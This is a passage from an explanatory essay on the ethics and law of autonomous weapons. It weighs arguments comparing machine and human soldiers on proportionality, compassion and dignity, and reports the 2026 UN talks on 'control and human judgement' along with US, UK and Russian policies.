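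The ban is narrow. At the crossing, the weapon's target is a vehicle, so the ban might not apply even though the strike kills the two fighters. If the vehicle is an ordinary car, the ICRC's other proposal would rule it out as a target, because only its use makes it military. If it is an armoured personnel carrier, both proposals allow the attack, and the weapon or its commander still has to choose between the bystander, the people at the bridge and the six injuries.

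### What machines should be compared with

Supporters of autonomous weapons often answer these worries by comparing the weapons with human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, argues that a robot need not be perfect as long as it behaves better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported having mistreated them.

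The American lawyer Michael Schmitt makes a legal version of the argument. The law does not demand certainty from human attackers, so he sees no reason to demand it from a machine. He also thinks armed forces could programme conservative casualty limits in advance. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an idealised human. He thinks psychological research gives little support to the idea that soldiers reason carefully and feel compassion under fire.

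All three rest on a strong moral point. A family living near a target has every reason to want the attacker that is less likely to kill them. If a machine halved that risk, anyone who insisted on a human attacker would be asking the family to accept twice the danger so that a human makes the decision.

One reply is to accept the standard but dispute the comparison between the machine and human soldiers. The survey describes ground troops, many of them exhausted, and a trained crew with the same sensors and warning software as the machine might do much better. The fair test is whether the machine outperforms that crew, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

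Averages can also hide a difference in the pattern of errors. Suppose crews attack the wrong target in 2% of strikes, with each error independent of the others, so that they make about 20 errors over 1,000 strikes. A machine has a 1% chance of containing a fault that misdirects every strike, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Over the same 1,000 strikes it averages ten errors, but has a 1% chance of making 1,000. In practice somebody would probably notice the fault before then, and a cap on the number of engagements would limit the damage. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt all asked for the September text to mention the number of engagements.

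Other critics reject the standard. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war, like a criminal trial, presupposes human judgement, and that killing without that judgement is arbitrary even if a person would have made the same decision. Human Rights Watch (2018) told an earlier session of the talks that machines lack the compassion that leads people to limit killing. It added that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life and so fails to respect the dignity of civilians and combatants.

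Heller's evidence weakens the claim about compassion, since soldiers also feel fear and hatred. The claim about dignity is harder to test. Artillery crews often kill people they never see, and few would say that the victims of a careless human gunner died with more dignity than those of a careful machine. But compassion still matters, because some soldiers decline to kill an enemy who is asleep or bathing, even though the law permits it. A weapon that attacks everything matching its profile can comply with the law and never spare anyone in this way. A designer could program it to spare some people, such as unarmed soldiers, but only in situations the designer had foreseen.

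Another reply to Arkin is that the legal duties bind people. A commander who knows only that a weapon has a better record than soldiers has not judged whether a particular attack is excessive. Schmitt could answer that choosing the most reliable weapon is part of that judgement, as it is with a guided missile. The Red Cross's focus on controlling effects is partly compatible with this answer. The case for keeping the decision human seems strongest when the target is a person or civilians are nearby, and weakest when the target is an incoming missile, since mercy does not apply to it.

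### The treaty talks and national policies

States discussed most of these limits in Geneva in September 2026 and adopted a weaker set. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair of the expert group said a week later that the text affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance, and specifies how people exercise both. Proportionality is part of that law, so the duty to avoid excessive harm still applies. In his summary, the chair did not mention any new test or formula for proportionality.

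Much of the argument concerned word order. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgement and control". Israel objected that this could imply continuous human control over a weapon's operation, and preferred "control and human judgement". Britain supported the change because it regards human control as only one of the controls an armed force may need. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both words. The adopted text uses the new order. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

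On that reading, a commander could activate a weapon with a least-harm rule after approving the rule's weights and limits. Bangladesh would probably ask whether the commander understood the circumstances in which the weapon would apply them.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that late changes also removed some safeguards from the final text, which no longer refers to ethical considerations, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The chair pointed to a remaining requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. For a least-harm rule, the loss of traceability could matter most, because an investigator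 would need a record of the scores to find out why the weapon chose the bridge.

American policy gives commanders more freedom than most of these proposals would. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, although senior officials must review some kinds of weapon before development and again before use. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates have argued that existing law does not require "meaningful human control" and that such wording could restrict legitimate capabilities. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

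Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. At the September talks, its delegate tied human judgement directly to the law on precautions, which requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and anticipated military advantage. This view is fairly demanding about what a person must consider, but it doesn't specify when they must do so.

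Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control. It also said that autonomous weapons offer large advantages under the law of war, which is close to Arkin's argument, but the delegate offered no evidence.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the two-year mandate agreed at the review conference in November uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and again called for binding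 rules.

Most states support negotiating a treaty. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members backed negotiations on binding rules, and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions met the same obstacle, so sympathetic governments concluded separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined.
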